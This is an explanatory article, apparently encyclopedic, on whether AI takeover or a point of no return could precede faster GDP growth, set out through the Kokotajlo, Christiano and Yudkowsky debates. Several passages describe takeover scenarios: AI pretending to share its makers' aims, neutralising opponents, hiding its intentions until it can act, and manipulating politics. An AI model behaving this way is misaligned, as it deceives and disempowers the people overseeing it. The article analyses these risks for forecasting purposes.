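# Whether AI takeover or another decisive AI transformation could come before GDP growth accelerates

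## Growth thresholds, takeover and the point of no return

Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predict that world output would grow far faster if machines did most of the work that people do now. A forecaster can then use the growth rate to date the arrival of such machines or judge how abruptly they arrive. The two best-known definitions based on growth come from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in 2018, and Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in 2020 that humanity could lose control of its future while the growth figures still looked ordinary. The dispute is about which effect of more capable AI would come first, faster growth or a loss of control. The order matters because a government or a public that waits for growth to accelerate may wait too long.

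### Output and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It counts only final goods and services to avoid double counting, so it includes a loaf of bread but not the flour the baker bought to make it. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. Economists call either figure "real" after adjusting it for price changes. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) also describes GWP as the number of people in the world times their average income, since the money that buyers spend becomes somebody's income. GWP does not measure what technology could do, so an AI system able to do a million people's jobs adds little to it while nobody uses the system.

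Growth compounds, so doubling times are easier to grasp than percentages. If output grows at a yearly rate g, it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

A handful of rates recur throughout the debate:

| Real growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | World average since 1900 |
| 9% | 8 years | Kokotajlo's working figure for a clear acceleration |
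| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's "explosive growth" |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Ten years of 3% annual growth would make the world economy about a third larger, while ten years at 30% would make it nearly fourteen times as large. Davidson illustrates this with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

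The threshold is tenfold partly because growth has sped up that much before. A guest on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) compared a tenfold increase to the speed-up that the Industrial Revolution brought. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) relies on estimates in which world growth rose tenfold twice, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But the older figures are very uncertain, and income per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

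### Two definitions built on growth

Christiano's criterion concerns "takeoff", AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes the criterion, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

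A takeoff that counts as "slow" under Christiano's test might take only a few years, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reserved the word for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. Even four years of 19% growth would be unprecedented for the world economy. Past growth mostly passes the test too, including the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first completing a doubling in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, where the records are thin.

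The test is about output, so steady technical progress can still fail it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AI output growing quickly from a tiny base and barely affecting total output until just before it dominates. A reply to the essay works through an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, and the total goes from two units to four. Over the four years before that, AI output had risen from almost nothing to one unit and human output had grown a little, so total output had already more than doubled and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people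 do. With human output growing at 3% a year, the total has risen by only about a quarter in the preceding four years, so the takeoff no longer counts as slow. The result therefore depends largely on whether AI output grows by more or less than about a factor of three a year.

It is also not clear what "world output" in the criterion refers to if nobody is left to buy or sell anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out this gap in his debate with Christiano (2021). He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI "consuming and transforming the solar system" within days counted as that one-year doubling.

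In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on the world matches that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kokotajlo's essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes her more precise definition of it as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described the same threshold as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She defined transformative AI by its impact to avoid arguments about whether it would be a single program or could have feelings.

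The assumption about use makes the definition conditional. Software qualifies if it *would* speed up growth tenfold when put to every profitable use, even if nobody uses it that way. A government might forbid the software, its owner might keep it secret, or firms might need years to reorganise around it, and in each case transformative AI would exist while measured growth stayed at 3%. Cotra's method also doesn't rely on sales figures or growth rates, because she estimates the year in which someone could afford the computation to train a suitable model.

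Her condition sets aside every obstacle except cost. A system that costs more to run than the workers it would replace is not profitable to use in their place, so it may not meet the definition even if a single copy, in the wrong hands or with the wrong aims, would be extremely dangerous.

Restatements of Cotra's definition often omit the condition that the software is used. Davidson's report defines transformative AI as AI that "drives" GWP to grow at roughly 20–30% a year, and pairs this with Cotra's probabilities of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. He then reasons that strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. That follows from his wording, which requires growth to actually accelerate, but not from Cotra's, because growth could stay ordinary for a century if nobody were allowed to use the software. A critic who says that transformative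 AI could arrive before growth accelerates contradicts only the shortened definition.

### Ways of losing control

On the other side of the comparison stand four terms that writers sometimes use as if they were interchangeable.

In Kokotajlo's essay, the **point of no return** is the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he adds that it will probably be a stretch of time rather than a literal day. It could come when a dangerous system is deployed, when that system finishes training, or years earlier, if weaker systems have already made a bad outcome hard to prevent. It may pass without any dramatic event, and the people living through it may not know that it has passed. Forecasters could still try to predict it. A commenter on the announcement of Cotra's draft recommended keeping her model but using it to predict the point of no return instead of transformative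 AI.

**Decisive strategic advantage** is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder might be an AI system, a company or a state, and it might hold the lead without using it. If the lead consists of software inside one organisation, rivals may not learn of it until it is too late to catch up. Gaining the advantage could take years of research, or much less if AI progress became very abrupt.

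A **takeover** happens when AI systems, or a small group of people using them, seize decisive power. Expectations about its speed vary widely. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, everybody dies within seconds. Kokotajlo also considers political and military campaigns, which would take longer and could be visible to the losing side, depending on the method. An army in the streets is hard to miss, but an AI that steers a political faction behind the scenes would be harder to notice because existing officials could stay in office.

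**Gradual disempowerment** is the loss of human influence without a seizure of power. Companies, governments and cultural institutions replace people with AI step by step, for ordinary reasons, until people have little influence over any of them. This would probably take years or decades. Every step could be public, even popular, but it would be hard to see the steps' combined effect or to find a moment when anyone would have reason to stop.

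A takeover by one very capable system might need no customers, so it could in principle come while growth is flat. Gradual disempowerment in the economy would happen through the wide use of AI in place of human workers. Wide use is also how AI would raise output, so in that case growth is much more likely to accelerate first, or at least at the same time. The point of no return doesn't fit either pattern neatly. It has passed by the time a takeover is complete, but it can pass long before any takeover begins.

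### Three claims about growth

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the claims that AI could raise growth, that it has raised growth, and that the statistics show it has.

The main parties to the dispute over whether takeover or faster growth would come first largely accept that AI is capable of raising growth. Kokotajlo thinks AI is the only technology likely to push the world economy into much faster growth within about twenty years. Yudkowsky mostly expects AI technology to be good enough for self-driving cars. The sharper doubts come from people who study growth, and are about how large the increase would be. Both participants in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, thought that AI throughout the economy would speed growth up, but one gave a 65% chance of at least a tenfold rise once AI automates most human tasks, and the other only 10–20%. The experts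 in a survey that Davidson cites expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, though they weren't prompted to think about AI. Davidson himself gives at least a 10% chance of growth reaching 30% a year at some point this century.

AI can raise growth only once it is deployed, and the two sides disagree about whether that will happen before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano expects AI to have transformed the economy by then, although he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky expects world GDP "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". The same summary reports his view that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because regulators can delay the car but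 not the catastrophe. Kokotajlo makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth accelerates, but that it could also come years afterwards.

The claim about statistics is partly about timing, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Kokotajlo's essay imagines American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would begin to suspect a new era of growth only at the end of the seven-year doubling, after years of growth at around 10%. Economists also disagree about how much of what AI produces real GDP would capture. Kokotajlo's case would stand even if the statistics were instant and perfect, because he argues that growth itself may not have changed yet.

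On their own, flat growth figures are therefore weak evidence about AI capability. Kokotajlo reports hearing people argue that transformative AI must be more than five years off, since otherwise AI would already be adding at least a little to world growth. That argument holds only if AI's contribution would show up promptly in the figures, and if systems with large economic effects come into wide use years before anyone builds a transformative one.

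## The argument that takeover could come before growth

Kokotajlo made his case on 29 December 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He began with six uses of growth figures that he thought wrong, or at least in need of a warning, including Cotra's definition of transformative AI and Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. He preferred Cotra's definition to a prominent alternative, which dates advanced AI by the first year in which GWP doubles.

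Two more arguments rely on the long history of economic output. The economist David Roodman built a model of that history in which growth speeds up as output rises, and in its median projection output reaches infinity in 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that this would put transformative AI at about 2037, though he thought Roodman would probably not forecast AI that way. Other people told Kokotajlo that growth had stagnated for about a century, so its long acceleration was over and transformative AI was very unlikely.

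The remaining two treat current growth as evidence. One, described earlier, is that transformative AI must be more than five years off. The other is that anyone who gives a 50% chance to transformative AI by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. Growth in 2025 was ordinary, at least in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that output was on course to grow by 3.7% in the fourth quarter, and that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put the year's productivity growth at roughly 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. Someone who accepts the 8% inference should now think transformative AI by 2032 is much less likely. Kokotajlo would not, because he expects growth to lag behind capability. The figures don't show who is right, because someone who expected transformative AI in 2080 would also have predicted ordinary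 growth in 2025.

### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo's argument starts from the premise that faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI. He therefore compares predicting AI from GDP to extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

Faster GDP growth and an AI-induced point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities. But they may result from different capabilities, and after different delays. Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to come together to show both that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

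The argument amounts to an inequality. Let C_T be the date when AI becomes capable of a takeover, and L_T the delay before the takeover happens. Let C_G be the date when AI becomes capable of accelerating world growth, and L_G the delay before growth accelerates. Takeover comes first if

C_T + L_T < C_G + L_G.

Moving the dates to one side and the delays to the other gives

C_T − C_G < L_G − L_T.

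Takeover can come first even if the dangerous capability arrives later, as long as it arrives less than L_G − L_T years later.

Most of Kokotajlo's scenarios supply a reason for one of the four terms to be large or small:

- C_T could be early because AI might become very good at persuasion, and ruin public debate about AI risk, before it can do much else.
- C_G could be late because mass automation requires AI that is cheaper than workers. A single system advising a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day.
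- L_G could be long because firms have to design products and build factories, because regulators stand in the way, or because rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market.
- L_T could be short because an AI with harmful aims might only have to neutralise its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". It could do this by supporting the officials and experts who already believed that its safety measures had worked. He also thought that a seizure of power through politics or war could take less time than rebuilding an economy.

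If T is the point of no return instead of the takeover itself, L_T can be negative, because people may lose the ability to prevent a takeover before any system could carry one out. Kokotajlo's earlier essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* gives examples. In one, a developer has a superhuman system that is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers will soon build and release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. AI is already changing the economy in this case, so growth might start to rise at about the same time as people lose their influence.

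### A numerical example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that AI capable of accelerating growth arrives in year 0 and AI capable of taking over arrives in year 2. If growth takes four years to respond and a takeover takes half a year, the takeover happens in year 2.5 and growth accelerates in year 4. The takeover comes 1.5 years earlier, even though the capability for it arrived second.

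Nobody knows these dates, so 1.5 years is better thought of as an average. If the lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of m years and a standard deviation of s years, then

P(takeover first) = Φ(m / s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With m = 1.5 and s = 3, this is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The result is sensitive to the growth delay:

| Growth delay (L_G) | Average lead of takeover over growth | Chance that takeover comes first |
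|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.5 years | 99% |
| 4 years | 1.5 years | 69% |
| 2.5 years | 0 | 50% |
| 1 year | −1.5 years | 31% |
| 6 months | −2 years | 25% |

With these numbers, growth is more likely than takeover to come first if its delay is less than two and a half years. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a similar delay, between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He puts a 25% chance on less than three years and a 50% chance on less than ten. If the growth delay were the same, there would be a more than 75% chance that it was long enough to make takeover more likely to come first. But growth could accelerate well before AI does half of all knowledge work, and might do so with less capable AI than he assumes at the start of his delay. His figures are best read as a sign that delays of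 several years are plausible.

Kokotajlo wrote that "variance and uncertainty are on my side". That is true for the claim that the two events probably won't coincide. Even if takeover and growth had the same expected date, a standard deviation of three years in the gap between them would put them within a year of each other only about 26% of the time. Uncertainty gives much less support to the claim that takeover will probably come first. If growth comes 1.5 years earlier on average, as in the fourth row of the table, doubling the standard deviation to six years raises the chance of takeover coming first from 31% to 40%, and further uncertainty could not raise it above 50%.

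Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive also mostly cancels out of the gap between the two capabilities, since a general slowdown in AI research would delay both. If a forecaster's standard deviation for each capability's date is ten years and the correlation between the dates is 0.95, the standard deviation of the gap is only about three years. So a forecaster can have little idea when transformative AI will come and still be fairly confident about the order of its effects.

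### The fork argument

Kokotajlo also sketched a "fork argument" that GDP is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come, whether or not the strategically important AI skills arrive together. If they arrive together, he thought a fast takeoff more likely, with GDP growth accelerating shortly after the point of no return, too late to warn of it. If they arrive separately, the skills that accelerate the economy could come before or after those that cause a point of no return.

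The first half of the argument is weak because AI could gain all the skills together but gradually. Kokotajlo's description includes a middle stage in which AI can do everything, "but badly and expensively". His conclusion follows if that stage lasts a few months, but if it lasts ten years, firms have time to use AI wherever mediocre work is good enough, and growth could accelerate long before any system could defeat determined opponents. This case fits Christiano's view that AI will have transformed the economy before the most powerful systems exist. Even if all skills improve at the same pace, C_T could be years later than C_G, because a takeover may require much more skill than a profitable product does.

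The second half is sound, but it shows only that either order is possible if the skills arrive separately. One order could still be far more likely than the other. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo answers a similar objection, that there may be several ways to cause a point of no return but there are many more ways to be economically useful, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. He replies that a few useful products wouldn't be enough. To accelerate world growth, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it might well have automated enough of them to make at least one point of no return possible.

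Whether that reply works depends on which tasks AI masters first. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI masters tasks in random order and that a takeover requires three particular ones. When AI can do 30% of all tasks, the chance that it can do those three is 0.3³, or under 3%. If there are ten separate routes to takeover, each requiring three different tasks, the chance that AI can complete at least one route is about 24%. Growth would therefore usually come first if the order were random, but it won't be. Programming, persuasion and planning need no robot body, and AI may master them well before it can do much of the physical work in the economy. Kokotajlo's reply is much stronger if a takeover needs only skills like these than if it also needs soldiers, factories and supply lines.

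### Takeoff speed without GDP

Kokotajlo also criticized using growth to measure takeoff speed. He wrote two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives the opposite of the answer Kokotajlo thought mattered.

In the first scenario, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect GWP. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, many developers are competing, and a series of smaller failures has alarmed everybody. Then somebody builds a human-level system that only pretends to share its makers' aims. It neutralises its opponents much faster than the economy can absorb the earlier inventions, so the point of no return comes while growth is still ordinary. AI research then speeds up so much that far more powerful technology exists by the time robots and self-driving cars are widespread. Growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff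 is fast by Christiano's test, even though people had years of warning.

In the second scenario, a government joins forces with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs to produce a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so hardly any employer would replace a worker with it. The system is poor at recognising and handling objects but good at science and at predicting what people will do, and it soon neutralises its opposition. The economy changes more gradually, because the system is expensive, computing power is scarce and some restrictions on its use remain. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, even though the public has hardly any time to react.

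Kokotajlo proposed to define a slow takeoff by what happens in the "crucial period", which he defined as the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return caused by AI. A takeoff is slower the more fully that period meets five conditions:

1. Warning shots: smaller failures happen before any catastrophic one, and people can learn from them.
2. Heterogeneity: the important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being adjusted copies of the same trained model.
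3. Risk awareness: many more people than before are seriously worried about AI.
4. Multipolarity: many projects are making progress, so no small group of them is far ahead.
5. Craziness: important things are happening fast, and new technology has upset earlier expectations about who has power and how they can use it.

A commenter named Ofer suggested adding foreseeability, the condition that nobody builds an AI with a transformative capability while most influential actors think such an AI is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered merging it with warning shots or risk awareness into a single measure of how surprised the relevant people are.

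This definition is closer to what a government would want to know, which is whether it will have warning and time to act, but it is much harder to apply. Kokotajlo admitted that it lacks precise criteria, but he preferred sharpening it to keeping a precise definition of the wrong thing. Some of the conditions can also be met while others aren't, for instance when many different developers compete but hardly anybody is worried. People may fail to notice when the crucial period ends, so they could be unable to tell whether they are still in it. And none of the conditions is about duration, so an eighteen-month takeoff could count as slow if it came with enough warnings. The definition therefore measures people's chances of staying in control more than it measures speed.

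### A poor proxy or a probable order

Kokotajlo drew two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker is that GDP is only a noisy guide to the date of a point of no return. This requires only that the capabilities or the delays could differ by years, which his scenarios make easy to believe. He argued that the plausibility of Christiano's expectations also supports this conclusion, because if growth might come years before or years after the point of no return, it is a poor way to date that point.

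The stronger conclusion, that the point of no return will probably come first, requires an estimate of the sizes in the inequality, and the essay doesn't contain one. Kokotajlo is right that having several scenarios makes it more likely that at least one comes true before growth accelerates. But the combined probability of many unlikely scenarios can still be small, and someone could write an equally long list of ways for AI to raise growth early. The best support would be evidence that growth delays are long. Matthew Barnett offered some from economic history in a comment on the essay. General-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer have tended to arrive well before the productivity growth they caused.

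The stronger conclusion also leaves open whether a point of no return will ever happen. The 69% in the worked example is conditional on a takeover happening eventually. If the chance of an eventual takeover were 30%, the chance of one before growth accelerates would be about 21%. A person could therefore believe that most of the danger from AI comes before growth accelerates and still think growth will probably accelerate first.

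Kokotajlo's later position is close to the first half of that sentence. His essay had called it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come first. About a year later, in a review for LessWrong's retrospective on its 2020 posts, he stood by the essay, wrote that the point of no return would "probably" come first, and added that most of the risk from AI lay in such cases. The same order of events appears in AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, a committee of company leaders and government officials gains power over humanity's future through a superintelligence that serves its aims. Rapid growth follows once the public gets access to the AI. The scenario illustrates his view but is not independent evidence for it.

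In the review, Kokotajlo also reported that he had discussed the essay with Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate first. When Kokotajlo asked for odds on particular scenarios, Christiano gave about 10% to a small group taking over the world because AI skills for politics or war were easier to develop or quicker to deploy than those for growth. He gave about 5% to developers hoarding the technology so tightly that growth didn't accelerate. He warned that he had made up both numbers on the spot. He also found the idea of a point of no return unclear, because whether people could still turn back depends on how much political will one assumes they have.

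Christiano also disputed the essay's historical precedent, that European powers conquered much of the world before world growth took off, and Kokotajlo took that objection seriously. But Christiano's main disagreement was about the growth delay. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that firms could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. In the worked example, cutting the growth delay from four years to one would make growth more likely to come first.

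## The argument that growth would come first

Christiano's expectation of short product cycles comes from a more general view of how technology improves, which he set out in a 2018 essay. People can usually build a worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. So before anyone has an extremely powerful AI system, somebody will have a slightly weaker one. The weaker system will also have large effects, because its developers will have made it as useful as they could. Output should therefore surge before anyone can dominate the world. Christiano's example was that AI would raise growth to 50% a year before it could raise growth to 100%, probably years earlier.

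This argument relies largely on the profit motive. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the economy, and then collect six months of enormous profits. This could happen even if nobody were cautious or public-spirited, as long as investors saw the opportunity and customers were free to buy.

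In the previous section's inequality, continuity puts C_G, the date when AI could accelerate growth, before C_T, the date when it could take over. Christiano expected the growth delay, L_G, to shrink gradually. Firms were slow to adopt the AI of 2018 and would be quick to adopt very powerful AI, so he thought they would adopt the systems in between at an intermediate speed.

### Output as a barometer of military power

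Christiano treated economic output as an indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. An AI that could do enough research and run enough factories to make the economy grow by 50% a year could also help to design and produce weapons. Its owner would have a large military advantage before anybody had an overwhelming one. Christiano added that a rival could spend less money earlier, gain a moderate advantage, and use it to take the leader's resources. If he is right, a sudden decisive strategic advantage is about as unlikely as a jump from 3% growth to 100%.

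He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the usual pattern of gradual progress. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* gives a reason to think they are a special case. Because of the way chain reactions work, engineers can't make a bomb much cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable, so a series of mediocre bombs was never going to precede the first good one. AI developers, by contrast, can easily build a cheap, mediocre system.

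That explanation supports the claim that progress is gradual more than it supports using GDP growth as a barometer. The atomic bomb transformed the military balance in 1945 but added almost nothing to world output. An AI capability could do the same if it were much more useful as a weapon than for producing goods and services.

### Precursors that change little

In a debate with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, did not displace other methods, but Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold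 2 was good enough to begin to.

Yudkowsky also gave examples of smooth improvement producing abrupt results, such as a nuclear reactor. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so after n generations a reaction is kⁿ times its original size. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with k = 0.999 shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size, while one with k = 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. He expected AI that improves AI to behave similarly, with little visible effect below the threshold and a runaway process above it.

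But there are values in between. With k = 1.0001, a reaction takes ten times as many generations to grow tenfold as it does with k = 1.001. Christiano similarly argued that if an AI system could improve itself enough to dominate the world within a day, an earlier system could have done so within a month and would have got there first. He thought the earlier system would exist years beforehand. Which of them is right depends on how fast researchers push AI through the region just above the threshold, compared with how fast self-improvement runs once it has started. The economy has time to respond if AI stays in that region for years, but if one upgrade carries AI across it, there may be no slow version to observe.

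Deception could also produce a jump. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait, because they would probably catch it if it acted. Once it can hide everything, it has a reason to act, so its behaviour might change suddenly even if its skill at concealment improved smoothly.

Much of the dispute concerned the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are broadly similar, but humans have vastly more influence on the world, which suggests that a modest improvement in intelligence can have an enormous effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a deliberately forced comparison of timescales. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double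 world output, so if AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year, that would count as a fast takeoff.

Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so those abilities could improve suddenly when a change happened to help them. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and will pick up any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that small design changes can produce very general intelligence, whatever the goal. Christiano's reply is stronger where developers can recognise an improvement before they make it than where they find one by accident.

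Christiano also argued from rates of progress. He expected AI in each field to become gradually more useful until it produced as much as people did. If AI's impact is doubling about once a year at that point, the next doubling should also take about a year, not weeks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress well enough to plot such a trend. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a fixed task requires, or how much revenue a fixed investment produces.

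### Barriers and investment

Yudkowsky thought that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly matter when permission to sell it takes years. He argued that regulation and institutional inertia would keep AI out of most of the economy until it was clever enough to get around them, and that by then it would also be clever enough to be lethal. He expected growth to stay on trend until the end and put that trend at 5% a year, though Christiano pointed out that world growth had been nearer 3–4% since 2010.

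Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to build things. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as areas where AI could raise output. He also argued that most people would not have to adopt AI for this to happen. Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%.

He also expected competition to prevent surprises. In 2021 he estimated annual research spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected the total to reach trillions. He explained the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a case of a well-funded laboratory leaping past a field of hobbyists. He thought this would be much harder to do in an industry that had already spent trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative research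 spending of $100 billion were followed by $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that, on his model, investment in the trillions was very unlikely before the end of the world. Even with that much investment, the dangerous system might be an odd prototype on the edge of the field. Most of the money spent on transport contributed little to the Wright brothers' aircraft, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Investment has since moved some way towards Christiano's picture. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) mentions a $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. This is evidence that investors will spend on AI on a huge scale, but they may not be funding every route to a dangerous system.

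Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to arrange a bet but could not agree on terms. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late for the warning to help. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but it was consistent with his model, and he could win the bet only when the world ended.

Growth coming first would not have reassured him much. He imagined a scenario in which crude AI persuaded voters to open borders and allow more housing, world output perhaps doubled in four years, and everyone still died afterwards. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refrained from using AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

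### Earlier accelerations

History offers some support for gradual growth, but AI Impacts found two ancient doublings that appear to fail Christiano's test. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years before that, with no sign of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The second case is inconvenient for the argument because it roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture, an earlier economic transformation.

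The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third period that failed Christiano's test. Output doubled during those centuries but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The period passes because output did double in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

Christiano had meant to set a threshold faster than any plausible precedent, and he accepted that he had not. He remained sceptical of the ancient figures and expected later revisions to make the accelerations look more gradual. Still, Cotra compares transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and on the available figures one of the two fails the test for a gradual takeoff. Two revolutions are also too few to justify much confidence either way.

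### The additive model

Christiano's reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* contains the simple model introduced earlier, in which total output is human output plus AI output. Its general form shows how the result depends on the speed of AI growth. Let H be human output, A be AI output, and r be the factor by which AI output grows each year. Human output changes little within one year, so total output doubles in that year if

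H + rA = 2(H + A).

Rearranging gives

A / H = 1 / (r − 2).

Total output doubles within a year only if r is greater than 2. The one-year doubling then begins when AI output reaches 1/(r − 2) of human output. If AI grows faster, the doubling begins while AI is a smaller part of the economy, so AI has had less time to raise output beforehand.

Now let human output grow by 3% a year over the preceding four years. Writing a for A/H at the start of the one-year doubling, total output has grown over those four years by a factor of

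(1 + a) / (1.03⁻⁴ + a r⁻⁴).

The takeoff is slow if this factor is at least 2. The last column of the table gives the time from the start of the first year with 9% growth to the start of the first one-year doubling.

| Yearly AI growth factor (r) | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth factor over the preceding four years | Time since 9% growth began |
|---|---|---|---|
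| 2.5 | 200% | 3.2 | 52 months |
| 3 | 100% | 2.2 | 39 months |
| 4 | 50% | 1.7 | 28 months |
| 5 | 33% | 1.5 | 23 months |

The boundary is at about r = 3.3. A four-year doubling has just finished at r = 3, but not at r = 4 or 5.

In every row, growth still accelerates before the one-year doubling. Even at r = 5, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, the first year of 9% growth begins almost two years earlier. A forecaster can therefore expect both a fast takeoff and some warning from growth.

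In the model, when the first year of 9% growth begins, AI output is about 3% of human output at r = 3 and 1.5% at r = 5. For takeover to come before this growth, AI would have to be able to seize power while producing no more than a few per cent of what people produce. Unlike Christiano, Yudkowsky finds that easy to believe.

### Complementarity and reinvestment

The additive model treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. In practice the two are partly complements, so together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. This raises output while AI is still weak and limits it later, when the work that only people can do becomes scarce. Both effects make a takeoff more gradual.

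As an extreme case, suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of human and AI work. Tripling the amount of AI work then always raises output by 73%. In the additive model, tripling AI output from 1% to 3% of human output raises the total by only 2%, while tripling it from 100% to 300% doubles the total. The complementary economy therefore gains much more from the same tripling when AI output is small, and less when it is large.

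In one kind of complementarity, AI does short tasks while people handle long projects. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make the takeoff clearly slow. Another participant in the discussion thought this complementarity was low enough to ignore.

The need for capital should also slow AI progress. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as researchers, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of progress. AI output was growing quickly partly because investment was too, and investors cannot keep multiplying their spending once it is a large share of the economy.

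Reinvestment works in the opposite direction. Christiano noted that very few people work on AI research, whereas a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. In the additive model, r would rise while AI was still a tiny part of output. Starting from 0.1% of human output, AI would take more than six years to reach the one-year doubling if it grew threefold a year, but only about two if it grew tenfold.

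Whether growth would come first depends partly on how one values AI research. If an hour of AI research counts the same as an hour of any other intellectual work, measured output may rise late and suddenly. Output rises earlier if the research is valued at what it will eventually be worth, and Christiano thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that measure.

### How much automation growth requires

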